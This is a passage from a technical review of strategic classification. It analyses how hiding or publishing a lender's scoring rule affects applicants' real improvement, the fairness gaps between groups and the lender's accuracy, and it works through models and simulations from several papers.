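A lender that cares only about prediction would use the true weights. In this model, those weights stay accurate however applicants respond, because a change in features changes true quality by exactly the amount the rule predicts. Hiding the rule therefore doesn't affect the lender's accuracy, but it affects applicants' resulting true quality.

Bechavod and colleagues prove that a hidden rule with the true weights never makes a group worse if the group's costs are decomposable. Its members then change only what they understand, and every such change that raises their estimated score also raises their true quality. If the rule that maximises total improvement is also safe for the group, so is any weighted average of that rule and the true weights, because improvement under the average is the average of the two improvements. A lender can then give up a little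 accuracy for more improvement without making that group worse.

The condition on costs matters. In the earlier example, paying bills and saving compete for the same cash. If the true weights are instead 0.28 on payment history and 0.96 on savings, an applicant who knows only about payment history improves it by 0.37 but runs savings down by 0.19. Their true quality falls by 0.07, even though the lender's rule is perfectly accurate. If the lender had published the rule, their true quality would have risen by 0.97.

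Publishing the true weights never lowers applicants' true quality, whatever the costs, because applicants then choose the change with the largest real gain after its cost, and they can always do nothing. Bechavod and colleagues see this as a reason for a bank to be more open if it wants accuracy first and better borrowers second. Their argument works if costs are decomposable, because publication then adds improvement in the directions applicants couldn't see and takes none away. With other costs, it can fail. In the table, publishing the true weights lowers total improvement from 1.5 to 1.25, so a bank with those priorities would prefer to keep the rule secret.

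*The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) also identifies conditions under which both sides benefit when a decision-maker anticipates applicants' responses. These conditions depend on how features cause outcomes. In addition, outcomes must be uncertain only within a limited range of features, and a reasonable amount of effort must be enough to move people out of that range.

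Avasarala and colleagues model applicants as Bayesians who combine a noisy signal with a prior belief. The danger for these applicants is a mistaken prior that they all share. Suppose that in the running example applicants believe lenders count savings against them, perhaps as a sign that they don't need the loan, and their prior mean is (0, −0.5). Acting on that belief alone would lower their true quality by 0.3. If they give the signal a weight of less than about 0.23, their true quality falls on average.

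### How much depends on the assumptions

The guarantee for published true weights requires applicants to understand the whole rule, which is easy if the rule is a weighted sum. In Xie and Zhang's example of a nonlinear rule, a company hires for a junior job, and an applicant with ability x between 0 and 1 has true quality 4x(1 − x). Quality peaks at 0.5 because people with much more ability are overqualified. The company uses this exact formula as its rule. All applicants start at 0.4, where their quality is 0.96, and they know only the slope of the score at that point, which is 0.8. Moving takes effort equal to the squared distance, so they move to 0.8, past the peak, and their quality falls to 0.64. If they had known the whole curve, they would have stopped at 0.48, with a quality of almost 1.

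This harm can occur with only one group and no linked costs, even when the rule is perfectly accurate. A simpler rule isn't necessarily safer. If the company has to use a straight line and most applicants are below the peak, the line that produces the most improvement slopes upward, which encourages the few already above the peak to move further from it.

When people must reach a pass mark, uncertainty about the scoring rule affects which features they choose to improve. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* models applicants who know how far they fell short and want to be fairly sure of passing next time. They prefer features that they expect to add more to their score and whose effect on it they are more certain of. Suppose a loan applicant needs one more point and knows that payment history earns exactly 0.5 per unit, while savings probably earn 0.6 but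 might earn only 0.3. To be safe, they would need 2 units of payment history or 3.3 units of savings. If each unit took the same effort, they would work on payment history, even if savings matter more for repayment.

The same paper points out that some real improvements are better than others. For example, a better diet and cholesterol-lowering drugs both reduce the risk of heart disease, but a doctor may prefer patients to change their diet. A patient who is unsure how the risk score treats diet may well choose the drugs.

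A lender that aims for the greatest total improvement can still harm some groups. In the table, such a lender harms the shopkeepers, while the one that maximises only accuracy does not. Real decision-makers may have neither aim. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that they can use secrecy to cover up mistakes, bias and neglect, and may deliberately choose a system that is hard to understand when a transparent one would work nearly as well. It suggests that this behaviour may be more likely among private decision-makers, which have different incentives and forms of accountability. None of the guarantees above apply to a lender that chooses its weights for such reasons.

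*Desirable Effort Fairness and Optimality Trade-offs in Strategic Learning* (Efthymiou, Fedorova and Podimata, 2025) extends the model to a decision-maker that can pursue either accuracy or total true quality, while an outside party, such as a regulator, decides which features people should have reason to improve. It also lets a change in one feature cause changes in others, which makes linked costs like the shopkeepers' more plausible, since effort put into one feature can easily damage another.

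Bechavod and colleagues mostly assume that the lender already knows the true weights, but they also describe how it could learn them. The lender first gives every feature a weight of zero, so that applicants have no reason to change their features, and records those features and how well applicants later repay. It then uses least squares to estimate the true weights in the directions in which each group varies. Next, the lender uses those weights as its rule, waits for applicants to learn from their friends, and measures how far each group moves on average. If costs are decomposable, adding the two groups' average moves and scaling the result to length 1 gives the rule with the largest total improvement. The lender does not need to know the cost matrices or what each group can see.

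The harder problem, raised by Miller and colleagues, is that data about people who haven't changed anything don't show which features cause repayment. Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod (2020), in *Causal Strategic Linear Regression*, address this by letting the decision-maker try a sequence of rules and observe people's outcomes, so that each rule serves as an experiment. They give separate methods for predicting outcomes after people respond, for improving those outcomes and for estimating the true weights. A lender using these methods would have to try out rules on real applicants, some of whose outcomes might get worse.

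Many models still assume that the link between features and outcomes stays the same after people change their features in response to a classifier. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) makes this assumption. Under its conditions, even a decision-maker that wrongly treats every change as gaming comes closer to the best classifier than one that ignores people's responses.

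Efthymiou and colleagues keep the assumption that applicants learn only from friends who changed nothing, which matters a great deal for the shopkeepers. Once some shopkeepers have responded, their incomes are 0.16 below average, and their scores are 0.12 points lower than their borrowing alone would explain. The next shopkeepers who learn from them can work out that income counts. If the lender kept the same rule, these shopkeepers would improve by 0.03 instead of getting worse by 0.16, so the harm would last for only one round of applicants.

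That correction happens only because linked costs led the first shopkeepers to change a feature they knew nothing about. In the counterexample with equal costs, group 2 changes only its payment history. Its members' savings stay exactly average, so later applicants learn nothing new and each cohort repeats the mistake. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025), applicants instead respond to a weighted average of all past rules, so their beliefs keep changing as the decision-maker revises its rule.

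## Why some groups gain less than others

Two groups that start at the same level can both improve under a hidden rule and still end up far apart. This may happen because they know different things about the rule, or because the same change is harder for one group to make. Publishing the rule removes a gap caused by unequal knowledge, but it often widens one caused by differences in how hard the change is.

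### Different knowledge of the rule

Suppose first that two groups have the same costs, as in the running example, and differ only in what their friends' scores reveal. Members of group g estimate a hidden rule w as Π_g w and respond to that estimate. Bechavod and colleagues measure how far apart the two groups' estimates are:

r(w) = ‖Π₁w − Π₂w‖.

This measure is called the *information overlap proxy*, although a larger value means the groups agree less. It is zero when both groups form the same estimate.

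The proxy limits how unequal the groups' improvement can be. With these costs, the difference between them is

I₁(w) − I₂(w) = w · (Π₁w* − Π₂w*),

where w* is the list of true weights. The dot product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths, and the lender's rule has a length of at most 1. The gap therefore can't exceed r(w*), the distance between the estimates the groups would form if the lender used the true weights. Bechavod and colleagues prove this for the rule that maximises total improvement, and the same argument covers any other rule the lender is allowed to choose.

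The actual gap can be far below the limit. Suppose the true weights are 0.8 on payment history and 0.6 on savings. If one group knows both weights and the other knows neither, their estimates are (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 0), which are 1 apart. The informed group improves by 1 and the other by 0, so the gap equals the limit. If instead one group knows only the weight on payment history and the other only the weight on savings, their estimates are (0.8, 0) and (0, 0.6). These are also 1 apart, but the groups improve by 0.64 and 0.36, a gap of 0.28. In the earlier example with job tenure as a third feature, the estimates are 0.94 apart and there is no gap.

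These cases differ because the proxy measures how different the groups' knowledge is, while the gap depends on how much more one group knows. Under the lender's best hidden rule, the gap is

(‖Π₁w*‖² − ‖Π₂w*‖²) ÷ ‖Π₁w* + Π₂w*‖.

Two groups therefore improve equally if their friends' scores reveal equally large parts of the true weights, even if the parts differ. The gap in improvement reaches its upper limit only if one group would learn nothing or if both groups would form identical estimates, in which case the gap and the limit are both zero.

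Bechavod and colleagues also ask when two groups improve equally whatever the true weights happen to be, this time allowing for different costs. They prove that this holds exactly when

A₁⁻¹Π₁A₁⁻¹ = A₂⁻¹Π₂A₂⁻¹.

Multiplying either side of the condition by w* on the left and right gives the square of how much that group would improve under a rule made for it alone. The condition therefore requires that, for every possible w*, the two groups would improve equally under their own rules. If their costs are equal, they must know exactly the same things, and if they both know the whole rule, their costs must be identical. A difference in either knowledge or costs is therefore enough on its own to produce a gap under some true weights.

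### Well-aimed effort can still bring little improvement

A group may improve very little because the part of the rule it can see rewards the wrong things, or because that part is small. Bechavod and colleagues separate these causes with a measure they call *per-unit improvement*. They scale the part of the rule that a group can see to length 1, so that only its direction matters, and calculate how much the group would improve in response. A group's per-unit improvement is optimal if no other rule with a visible part of the same size would make the group improve more.

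They prove that two groups can both have optimal per-unit improvement while one improves far more than the other. One group sees only the first of two features, the other sees only the second, and nearly all the true weight is on the second. If the true weights are 0.1 and 0.995, the lender's best hidden rule uses those same weights. The first group then improves by 0.01 and the second by 0.99. Neither group wastes effort, because each works on the only feature it sees and the rule rewards that feature in the right direction. The ratio between the two improvements grows without limit as the first weight approaches zero.

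Groups can also improve equally while each improves less than it could. In the example with job tenure, each group has a per-unit improvement of 0.71 when 0.75 was possible, because the extra weight on job tenure draws some of their effort away from features that matter more for repayment.

Per-unit improvement is guaranteed to be optimal if the groups' information doesn't overlap at all, or if the groups know the same things and have proportional costs. Only the second case does much to make the groups equal, and even then one group may improve less because its costs are higher.

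### Gaps in simulated populations

Bechavod and colleagues calculated these gaps for simulated applicants built from two public datasets. Taiwan-Credit records whether credit-card customers defaulted, and Adult contains US census records that researchers often use to predict income. For each dataset, they fitted a weighted sum to the outcomes, treated its weights as the true ones and assumed that any given change takes everyone the same effort.

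They then split people by age, education, marriage or country, assuming that people learn mostly from others like themselves. Members of each group know the rule exactly along the five directions in which the group varies most (its top five principal components) and know nothing about the rest. Finally, they calculated the rule that produces the largest total improvement and each group's response to it.

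| Dataset | Groups compared | Gap in improvement | Limit set by the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan-Credit | Aged 25 or under; over 25 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Taiwan-Credit | College or graduate school; high school | 0.05 | 0.52 |
| Taiwan-Credit | Married; not married | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| Adult | Aged 35 or under; over 35 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Adult | From Western countries; from elsewhere | 0.66 | 0.89 |
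| Adult | High school or more; less than high school | 0.20 | 0.77 |

Every gap is below its limit, as the theorem guarantees whenever costs are equal, so this result doesn't test the theory. The simulations are more useful for showing how loose the limit is. In the Taiwanese data, the two education groups have the highest limit but the smallest gap, so the proxy would be a poor way to decide which groups to worry about. In the Adult data, every group's per-unit improvement came close to its maximum, even for the two country groups, whose total improvement differed by 0.66.

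The differences in knowledge between groups are an assumption of the simulation. Nobody in either dataset saw a friend's score or changed anything in response to one. The researchers say they chose the groups using "folklore ideas" about how people form social circles, but real circles may differ, since many 25-year-olds presumably ask their parents about loans. The researchers also chose the number five and the integers that represent categories such as education in Adult. Different choices could change what each group appears to know.

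The simulated responses are also unrealistic because they treat every feature, including age, as equally easy to change for every applicant. This assumption means that publishing the rule would reduce every gap in the table to zero by construction. The fitted weights also reflect correlations, which may not hold when people change their features. The table is evidence that gaps of this size could arise if knowledge were divided along these lines, but not that real borrowers' knowledge is divided this way.

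In a second set of simulations, the researchers gave the groups different costs by drawing each entry of the cost matrices at random between −1 and 1. One of the two Taiwanese age groups then became worse at repaying. But a matrix drawn this way can assign a negative cost to some changes. Applicants would then gain by making those changes without limit, so no best response exists. The second set is therefore much weaker evidence than the first.

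### Different costs of changing features

Unequal costs cause inequality even when everyone knows the rule. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) consider two groups whose qualified applicants have the same features, but one group faces proportionally higher costs. They prove that this group has a larger *social burden* (the average cost qualified applicants must bear to be accepted), and that raising the pass mark never narrows the difference. In *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) find that the best classifier an institution can publish wrongly accepts some low-cost applicants and wrongly rejects some high-cost ones. They also find that subsidising the high-cost group can leave both groups worse off.

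Avasarala and colleagues ask how such gaps change when applicants see only a noisy signal of the weights. They compare a low-cost group with a high-cost group, for which every change takes more effort. They study the gap in the average rise in scores and the gap in the average net gain, which is the rise in score minus the cost of effort. Their printed definition of the net-gain gap leaves out the factor of one half in the cost, but their model and proofs include it.

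In the main numerical example, the rule gives weights of 1 and 0.5 to two features, which could stand for payment history and savings. The cost matrices are diag(2, 1) for the low-cost group and diag(4, 3) for the high-cost group, so improving payment history takes the high-cost group twice as much effort and saving takes it three times as much. If the lender publishes the rule, the low-cost group raises each feature by 0.5, and its score rises by 0.75. The high-cost group raises payment history by 0.25 and savings by 0.17, and its score rises by 0.333, which leaves a score gap of 0.417. After subtracting the cost of effort, the low-cost group gains 0.375 and the high-cost group gains 0.167.

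Among naive applicants, who take the signal at face value, the average score gap is the same at every level of noise because the effects of noise on scores cancel out. But more noise makes individual results more scattered, especially in the low-cost group. At a noise level of σ = 0.67, the standard deviation of the rise in scores is about 0.48 for the low-cost group and 0.20 for the high-cost group.

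The gap in net gain shrinks as noise increases, and eventually it reverses. Wasted effort doesn't cancel out, and people who can change their features easily react more strongly to every misleading hint. On average, noise adds half of σ² times the trace of A⁻¹ (the sum of its diagonal entries) to the cost of effort. The average net gains are therefore

- 0.375 − 0.75σ² for the low-cost group
- 0.167 − 0.29σ² for the high-cost group.

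The two are equal at σ = 0.67. With more noise than that, the high-cost group comes out ahead.

Avasarala and colleagues suggest that a lender interested in fairness should choose this noise level, because it equalises net gains without affecting the average score gap. They also acknowledge that each group gains most under full disclosure, so equalising the gains requires the lender to withhold some information. By the formulas above, both groups net only 0.03 at σ = 0.67. The high-cost group loses about four fifths of what it would have gained from a published rule, and the low-cost group loses even more. At σ = 1, both groups would have done better to change nothing, and the high-cost group is ahead by 0.25 only because it loses 0.125 while the low-cost group loses 0.375.

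### Equality through smaller gains

Bayesian applicants give less weight to a noisier signal, so noise can't make the gap between groups grow without limit. If both groups have the same prior belief, the average score gap is a weighted average of the gap when everyone knows the rule and the gap when everyone acts on the prior alone. The weight on the first gap is β, the weight applicants give to the signal. The score gap can therefore be zero at an intermediate level of transparency, but only if the low-cost group would score lower when everyone acts on the prior alone.

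One prior that Avasarala and colleagues consider has a mean of (−0.5, −2). Applicants with this prior wrongly believe that a good payment history counts against them and that savings count heavily against them. The paper plots only the score gap for this case. The table below adds the underlying rises in score, calculated from the response formula.

| Weight on the signal | Low-cost group's score | High-cost group's score | Gap |
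|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (complete secrecy) | −1.25 | −0.46 | −0.79 |
| 0.655 | +0.06 | +0.06 | 0 |
| 1 (full disclosure) | +0.75 | +0.33 | 0.42 |

Under complete secrecy, the low-cost group does worse because it can act on the mistaken belief more easily. At a weight of 0.655, both groups gain only 0.06 points, while full disclosure would give the high-cost group more than five times as much. The effort isn't worth it for most people at that weight. After costs, the average low-cost applicant is at least 0.06 worse off than if they had done nothing, and the average high-cost applicant gains at most 0.01.

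The best policy depends on what applicants get wrong. If their prior mean is (0.5, 2), they greatly overrate savings. Under complete secrecy, the low-cost group then saves far too much and raises its score by 1.25, compared with 0.46 for the high-cost group. Secrecy therefore widens the score gap from 0.42 to 0.79, and a lender that wanted equal scores would do best to publish the rule. Few lenders know what applicants already believe, which they would need to know to choose the right amount of noise.

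The pattern for net gains is simpler. If an applicant's estimate differs from the real rule w by an error e, their net gain is

½ w · A⁻¹w − ½ e · A⁻¹e.

The first term is their net gain if they knew the rule, and the second is their loss from the error. Both terms are larger for the low-cost group. So when the groups share a prior and receive equally noisy signals, the low-cost group's lead in net gain is never larger than under full disclosure. Withholding information can narrow or reverse that lead, but only by making both groups worse off on average.

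This also explains why the gap can be smallest at an intermediate level of noise. Suppose the prior mean is exactly right but applicants are unsure of it, with a variance of 1 for each weight. Under full disclosure they make no errors, and the groups net 0.375 and 0.167. Under complete secrecy they ignore the signal and act on a prior that is correct on average, so they net the same amounts. In between, applicants act on errors in the signal. They lose most when the signal is as noisy as the prior, at σ = 1, where the groups net 0.19 and 0.09. The gap falls from 0.21 to 0.09 only because these errors make both groups worse off. If applicants are even less sure of their prior, the gap can close, reverse, close again and reopen as the noise increases.

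Avasarala and colleagues conclude that more transparency isn't always better. That is true if the only aim is to minimise the difference between groups, but the high-cost group in these examples would be right to prefer a published rule. *Partial Fairness Awareness* also supports disclosure, proving that hiding which fairness constraint a decision-maker applies raises costs for both advantaged and disadvantaged applicants.

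Equality that comes from everyone gaining less is easier to defend when applicants compete for a fixed number of places. If a university admits the top hundred applicants, admission depends on rank, so an applicant who finds it harder to improve their score may benefit from a fall in everyone's scores if their rivals' scores fall more. The model doesn't cover this case, because each applicant's reward depends only on their own score.

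### When groups differ in both knowledge and costs

Avasarala and colleagues also combine the two sources of inequality. They give each group a prior mean of Π_g w, so applicants are right on average about the part of the rule their circle reveals and put no weight on the rest. For example, people in formal employment might know how a lender treats steady income and tax returns, while gig workers know how it treats irregular earnings. Everyone then receives an equally noisy signal about the whole rule.

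If costs are equal, more transparency always narrows the gaps between groups. The score gap is 1 − β times its value under complete secrecy. If costs are also decomposable, the gap in net gain shrinks faster, to (1 − β)² times its value under complete secrecy. In the running example, suppose one group knows both weights and the other knows only about payment history. Under complete secrecy, they differ by 0.36 in score and 0.18 in net gain. If applicants give the signal a weight of one half (β = 0.5), the differences fall to 0.18 and 0.045.

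The information overlap proxy also limits the gap here. With the running example's costs and a rule of length 1, the score gap is at most (1 − β) times r(w). Unlike in the examples with unequal costs, the gap closes because the less informed group catches up.

When costs also differ, the effect of publishing the rule depends on what each group already knew. The next table uses the weights and costs from the paper's main example, with illustrative assumptions about each group's knowledge. The score increases under complete secrecy are additional calculations. Whatever the groups knew at first, publishing the rule changes their score increases to 0.75 and 0.33, a gap of 0.42.

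| Low-cost group knows about | High-cost group knows about | Low-cost group's rise | High-cost group's rise | Gap under secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | Payment history | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Both features | Payment history | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Savings | Payment history | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Savings | Both features | 0.25 | 0.33 | −0.08 |

Publication narrows the gap only in the second row, where only the high-cost group has anything to learn. In the first row, both groups learn about savings, but the low-cost group can do more with the information, so the gap grows from 0.25 to 0.42. Publication raises the high-cost group's score in the first three rows and doesn't lower it in any row.

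Avasarala and colleagues prove general versions of these results for decomposable costs. The low-cost group can score higher at every level of transparency and under every possible rule only if it already knows everything the high-cost group knows. Some level of noise can close the score gap under every possible rule only if the high-cost group knows the whole rule beforehand and the low-cost group knows none of it, because lower costs would put the low-cost group ahead on any feature both groups knew about. They expect this to be rare, and it probably is, because people with more resources tend to have better information too.

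For the same reason, it is harder to assume that both groups receive equally noisy signals. Someone who can pay for a credit adviser probably gets a clearer picture of the rule than someone who relies on advice online. Suppose that in the main example the low-cost group learns the rule exactly, while the high-cost group receives a noisy signal (σ = 0.67) and treats it as accurate. The low-cost group then nets 0.375 and the high-cost group 0.03. The gap is 0.34, compared with 0.21 under a published rule and zero if both groups had received signals this noisy.

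## What hiding the rule costs the decision-maker in accuracy

A lender might not mind that secrecy wastes applicants' effort if its own decisions stay accurate. In the model of Bechavod and colleagues, the decisions stay accurate if the lender uses the true weights. In the model of Ghalme and colleagues, secrecy can ruin the lender's accuracy. Their lender makes yes-or-no decisions, and nothing applicants do changes their ability to repay, so every change they make counts as gaming.

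### A strict rule that applicants cannot see

Hardt and colleagues countered gaming by raising the cut-off by the most that applicants would be willing to raise their scores. Suppose a lender's applicants have scores that follow a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and those whose original score is above 0 are qualified. Each extra point takes one unit of effort, and acceptance is worth 2 units more than refusal, so nobody will raise their score by more than 2 points. If the lender publishes a cut-off of 2, it makes no mistakes, because every qualified applicant can reach 2 with worthwhile effort and no unqualified applicant can.

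This remedy depends on qualified people knowing how much to raise their scores, since about 95% of them start with scores below 2 and have to improve to get the loan.

Ghalme and colleagues ask what happens if the lender uses a rule of this kind but keeps it secret. Applicants estimate the rule from a sample of other people's features and the lender's decisions about them. The lender expects this estimate to be close enough that applicants will behave as if they knew the real rule. The researchers call such a lender the "optimistic firm" and think many firms would take this approach, because nearly all methods for building rules that withstand gaming assume that applicants know the rule.

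The *price of opacity* is the lender's error rate when the rule is secret minus its error rate when the same rule is public:

price of opacity = err(f, f̂) − err(f, f).

f is the real rule, f̂ is the estimated rule, and err(f, f̂) is the share of applicants the lender misjudges when it uses f and the applicants respond to f̂. A price of 0.1 means ten more wrong decisions per hundred applicants.

### How a small mistake spreads

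Ghalme and colleagues analyse the example above in general form. The figures that follow are additional calculations.

Suppose the lender's cut-off is 2, but applicants believe it is 1.9. Their estimate is almost perfect, since it differs from the real rule only for the 0.6% of applicants who start with scores between 1.9 and 2. But the 47.1% who start between 0 and 1.9 raise their scores to exactly 1.9, because they see no benefit in going further, and the lender refuses them all. The 0.6% who start between 1.9 and 2 think they have already passed, so they do nothing, and the lender refuses them too. In total, it wrongly refuses 47.7% of applicants. Refusing everyone would produce an error rate of 50%, which is only slightly worse.

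If applicants believe that the cut-off is 2.1, those who start between 0.1 and 2.1 raise their scores to 2.1 and get the loan. Only the 4% of applicants who start between 0 and 0.1 lose out, because they think the cut-off is too far away and don't try. Beliefs of 1.9 and 2.1 are both wrong by 0.1, but the lower one reduces the lender's accuracy by about twelve times as much.

The error at 1.9 affects many people because everyone who responds to a cut-off stops at the same score. Few people start between 1.9 and 2, so an estimate that is wrong only in that range looks very accurate when applicants check it against people's original scores. Once applicants act on the estimate, nearly half the population ends up in that range.

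Ghalme and colleagues call the people whose decision changes because of secrecy the *enlargement set*. In symbols, it contains every applicant x for whom

f(Δ_f(x)) ≠ f(Δ_f̂(x)),

where Δ_f(x) means the applicant's features after a best response to f. With a belief of 1.9, the enlargement set is everyone who starts between 0 and 2. With a belief of 2.1, it is everyone between 0 and 0.1.

They prove that the lender would accept every person in this set if the rule were public, but refuses all of them when it is secret. Their proof goes case by case, but there is also a shorter argument. Under a public rule, everyone who can pass by making a change worth making does so. Anyone who passes a secret rule has found such a change, and would have found the same one or an easier one if the rule had been public. Hiding a given rule can therefore reduce the set of people who are accepted, but never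 add anyone to it.

### When secrecy must reduce accuracy

Whether these lost acceptances hurt the lender depends on who loses them. Each qualified person in the enlargement set is a new mistake, and each unqualified person is a mistake that secrecy corrects. Therefore

price of opacity = share of applicants who are in the set and qualified − share who are in the set and unqualified.

The public rule would have wrongly accepted every unqualified person in the enlargement set, so their share can't be larger than that rule's error rate. Secrecy therefore raises the error rate by at least the size of the enlargement set minus twice the public rule's error rate. This gives the paper's main theorem, that secrecy is certain to reduce accuracy if the enlargement set is more than twice the public rule's error rate. For example, if a public rule misjudges 10% of applicants and secrecy changes the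 decision for 25%, the error rate rises by at least 5 percentage points.

The theorem implies that hiding a rule reduces accuracy most when the rule is good. As a lender collects more data, the error rate of its public rule falls, so a smaller enlargement set is enough for secrecy to reduce accuracy. Ghalme and colleagues point out that the lender could shrink this loss by discarding some of its data, but its rule would then probably be worse.

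They also state that the price can come arbitrarily close to 1 in a version of this example where scores cluster tightly around the point that separates qualified from unqualified people. This can't be right, because only qualified people add to the price and half of the population is unqualified, which limits the price to 0.5. Their own formula gives the same limit. The price can be close to 1 if nearly everyone is qualified. For instance, if scores clustered tightly around 1, a belief of 1.9 would lead the lender to refuse almost everyone, although almost everyone was qualified.

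### Simulated applicants

Ghalme and colleagues first simulated the bell-curve example with 5,000 people. The lender learned its rule from 4,000 of them, and the other 1,000 were the applicants. Each applicant saw the lender's decisions on their own sample of 4 to 4,096 people, which always included at least one acceptance and one refusal. The price of opacity was about 0.5 with the smallest samples. It fell to about 0.3 at around 100 examples and then stopped falling, although the applicants' estimates of the rule were already nearly perfect at about 30 examples.

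The arithmetic above may explain why more examples stopped helping. Everyone who acts on a belief below 2 falls short, so any such belief produces the same result as a belief of 1.9. Larger samples bring the guesses closer to the cut-off, but some are still slightly too low, and these reduce the lender's accuracy as much as guesses that are far too low. In a separate simulation with one feature, the accuracy loss was near 0.35 in about half of the runs and zero in the other half. This all-or-nothing pattern almost disappeared with two or more features. The loss was highest with two features and declined slowly as the researchers added more, but it remained large even with well over a hundred.

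The other main simulation used 20,222 loan records from the peer-to-peer lending platform Prosper. The records are real, but the applicants' responses to the rule are simulated. Ghalme and colleagues chose six features that borrowers could plausibly change:

- available credit
- the amount requested
- the share of accounts without late payments
- use of bank cards
- the number of credit inquiries
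- the length of the credit history.

A simple rule classified 84% of the unmodified records correctly. The method of Hardt and colleagues did about as well when simulated applicants knew the rule and responded to it. When the same rule was secret and applicants had few examples to learn from, accuracy was about 9 percentage points lower, as low as if nobody had responded. The loss shrank with more examples, but it was still about 4 points when each applicant had 4,096, far more than anyone could collect from friends.

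The applicants' mistakes also changed as their samples grew. With 128 examples, some applicants moved in the right direction and others in directions that seemed arbitrary. With 1,024, most moved in the right direction, but many stopped just short of passing.

Ghalme and colleagues also tested applicants who add a safety margin by moving further in the same direction, spending an extra 1% or 10% of their maximum budget. This reduced the accuracy loss when samples were large, but eliminating it took both about 1,000 examples and the 10% margin. The margin is much more effective in the one-feature example. If applicants who believe the cut-off is 1.9 go up to 0.2 points further, without spending more than 2 in total, everyone who starts between 0 and 1.9 gets the loan. The lender then wrongly refuses only the 0.6% who think they have already passed. The accuracy loss of 47.7 points therefore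 depends heavily on applicants aiming exactly at their best guess. With several features, a safety margin helps less because an applicant may be moving in the wrong direction.

Another limitation of the Prosper simulation is that Ghalme and colleagues counted a borrower as qualified if Prosper's own risk grade was B or better. Their simulated lender therefore learns to imitate Prosper's predictions, without data on whether anyone repaid. The records also include only loans that attracted enough funding. The simulation shows that the effect can be substantial with realistic features, but it doesn't measure how much accuracy any real lender has lost.

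### Applicants with few connections

Secrecy hurts some qualified borrowers much more than others. When applicants had only small samples to learn from, the secret rule refused roughly half of the qualified applicants whom the public rule would have accepted. That share fell as the samples grew. Ghalme and colleagues conclude that a secret rule is unfair to people who don't know many other borrowers.

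Two users of a social network that Prosper used to run illustrate this. In this part of the simulation, each user learns from the features and decisions of their friends and their friends' friends. Borrower E, who is not well connected, is just short of approval and could afford the change needed to get it, but wrongly concludes that it would cost too much and doesn't try. Borrower C would have been approved without changing anything. However, only one of C's contacts was approved, which makes C's estimate of the rule so inaccurate that C changes features that were already good enough and loses the loan.

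Borrower B makes a similar mistake with less serious consequences. Most of B's contacts were refused too, so B makes unnecessary changes, but the lender still approves the loan. The decision is correct either way, so the price of opacity doesn't include B's wasted effort, and a lender that looked only at its accuracy would not notice it.

C's case also shows that the mix of contacts matters as well as the number. Someone who knows many people, nearly all of whom were refused, may have a worse estimate than someone who knows a few people on each side of the cut-off. The general finding about connections comes from varying the size of random samples, and the researchers chose the individual stories as illustrations. They didn't test whether well-connected users as a group did better than isolated ones. Only 994 users in the matched data had any connections.

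### When the price is negative

Secrecy can also make a lender more accurate. Ghalme and colleagues simulated a population that was a mixture of two overlapping bell curves, and found that secrecy reduced errors no matter how many examples applicants had. A secret rule can even make fewer errors than the best possible public one. Podimata likewise says that secrecy can increase or reduce errors, depending on the conditions.

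The one-feature example shows how this can happen. People above 0 are still qualified. The table gives the lender's error rate for three cut-offs, and these figures are again additional calculations.

| Cut-off | Public | Secret, guesses 0.1 too low | Secret, guesses 0.1 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.7% | 0% | 47.1% |
| 1 | 34.1% | 34.1% | 31.6% |
| 2 | 0% | 47.7% | 4.0% |

A public cut-off of 0 works badly because everyone who starts between −2 and 0 games their way to a loan. If the lender hides the cut-off and applicants guess slightly too low, those people all fall short, and only people who started above 0 get loans. The price of opacity is then −47.7 points, meaning that hiding the rule reduces the error rate by that amount. At a cut-off of 1, low guesses change the decision for 68.3% of applicants, exactly twice the public error rate. Half of these applicants are qualified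 and half are not, so the new errors cancel out the corrected ones and the price of opacity is zero.

So a lender with a lenient rule may gain from hiding it, while one with a strict rule that relies on qualified people to raise their scores usually loses. The direction of applicants' mistakes also matters a lot, as the two columns for secret rules show. With a cut-off of 0, a difference of 0.2 in what applicants believe takes the lender from no mistakes to misjudging almost half of the applicants.

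Ebrahimi and colleagues find a similar mixture of gains and losses when applicants misjudge the weights of a rule. A firm can lose even when applicants are bad at gaming its rule, if the misjudgement leads many qualified people to stop short of the pass mark or not try, while unqualified people still get over it.

Ghalme and colleagues measure the accuracy lost to secrecy by comparing a hidden rule with a public one, assuming that everyone understands the public rule and responds to it perfectly. In the user study by Ebrahimi and colleagues, however, people tended to underestimate the most important feature and overestimate the least important one, and they did worse when the rule had more features or more unequal weights. If people make such mistakes with a public rule, publishing it may recover only part of the lost accuracy.

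*Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes the same kind of failure when the rule is public. Some people weigh the effort of changing their features more heavily than the loan they might gain, so they don't try even when it would be worthwhile. A lender that has raised its cut-off because it expects everyone to respond will then refuse qualified people who didn't change, which the paper calls *over-defence*. The same thing happens to borrower E, except that E gives up because of a bad estimate. A strict cut-off is therefore risky whenever qualified people may not respond to it, whether because of secrecy or for another reason.

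### A decision-maker that anticipates the guesses

The optimistic firm loses accuracy because it prepares for the wrong response. Ghalme and colleagues point out that when the firm hides its rule from applicants, it also no longer knows what they will do. They therefore consider a second decision-maker, which knows exactly what estimate applicants would form of any rule it might use.

This decision-maker starts with a sample of people's original features and true quality. For each rule it might choose, it works out what applicants would believe, how they would respond to that belief, and whom the rule would then accept. It picks the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the sample. Ghalme and colleagues prove that with enough examples, this method comes as close as desired to the best secret rule. The method needs more examples if the available rules, combined with the responses to them,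 can sort people in more complicated ways.

In the one-feature example, such a lender could avoid all mistakes. It would set the cut-off at 0 if it knew that applicants always guess 0.1 too low, and at 1.9 if it knew that they always guess 0.1 too high. In the second case, applicants would aim for 2, which only qualified people can reach.

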